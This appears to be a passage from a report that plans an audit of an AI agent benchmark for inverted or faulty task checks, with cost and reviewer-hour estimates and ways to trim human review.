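New faults can appear after the release, so the team should keep its tools. For Terminal-Bench, Buchanan and colleagues set up two automated checks that maintainers can run on any proposed change to a task. One has a model review the instruction and the available run logs, and the other rebuilds the environment and runs the reference solution. Our team's version of the second check should also include the opposite run. Repeating the runs every few months is also worthwhile, even if nobody has edited a task, because outside software may have changed.

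### What it costs

| Work | Published figure | Estimate for this benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Automated audit by an agent that can open files | about $0.60 per task (Wang and colleagues) | $300 |
| Writing and running test cases with a model | $0.78 per task (SimAudit) | $390 |
| Human review of flagged and sampled tasks | 404 hours for 200 tasks (Dan and colleagues) | 384 hours for 190 tasks |

The automated audit could cost somewhat more or less, since Wang and colleagues' averages ranged from $0.40 per task for questions about images to $0.80 for OSWorld. BenchGuard is a cheaper alternative, and would cost about $144 for 500 tasks at the price Tu and colleagues paid to run it with five models. The SimAudit figure is a rougher guide because it comes from simulated robots.

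The estimate of human hours could be too low because Dan and colleagues gave a second independent review only to high-priority flags. Two full reviews of all 190 tasks could take up to about 770 hours. The team also has to write 200 goal sentences and confirm the expected verdicts for 500 tasks, which adds 35 hours at three minutes each. The total is then roughly 420 to 800 hours, or four to eight weeks for three people. At $100 an hour, their work would cost $42,000 to $80,000, and the models would cost less than $1,000.

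A team with less money should therefore cut human review first, and there are several ways to do so:

1. Sort the flags quickly before reviewing any in full. Tu and colleagues spent about 13 seconds on each of their unmatched reports. That is too fast to settle a difficult case, but long enough to set aside reports that are only about vague wording or missing software.
2. Use one reviewer when a test run has already proved the fault. If the correct run fails and the opposite run passes, a second person only has to confirm that the runs match the instruction.
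3. Postpone faults that merely make a check too strict or too lenient. They affect scores too, and there are probably many more of them, but they aren't the target of this audit.
4. Reduce the random sample, or omit it. This saves about two hours per task but leaves the team with little idea of what it missed.

The opposite runs and the goal sentences for the rewritten tasks should be the last things cut, because they take little time or money and directly target inversion. A minimal audit could consist of these and one automated audit. One person would need about 10 hours to write the 200 goal sentences, 10 hours to confirm the expected verdicts for the same tasks, and 20 hours to review the ten most suspicious cases. The audit would take a week's work and cost a few hundred dollars. It should find most of the fully inverted checks among the rewritten tasks, but it could easily miss a check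 that is reversed only at a threshold. The change log should state that the team has no estimate of how many inverted checks remain.
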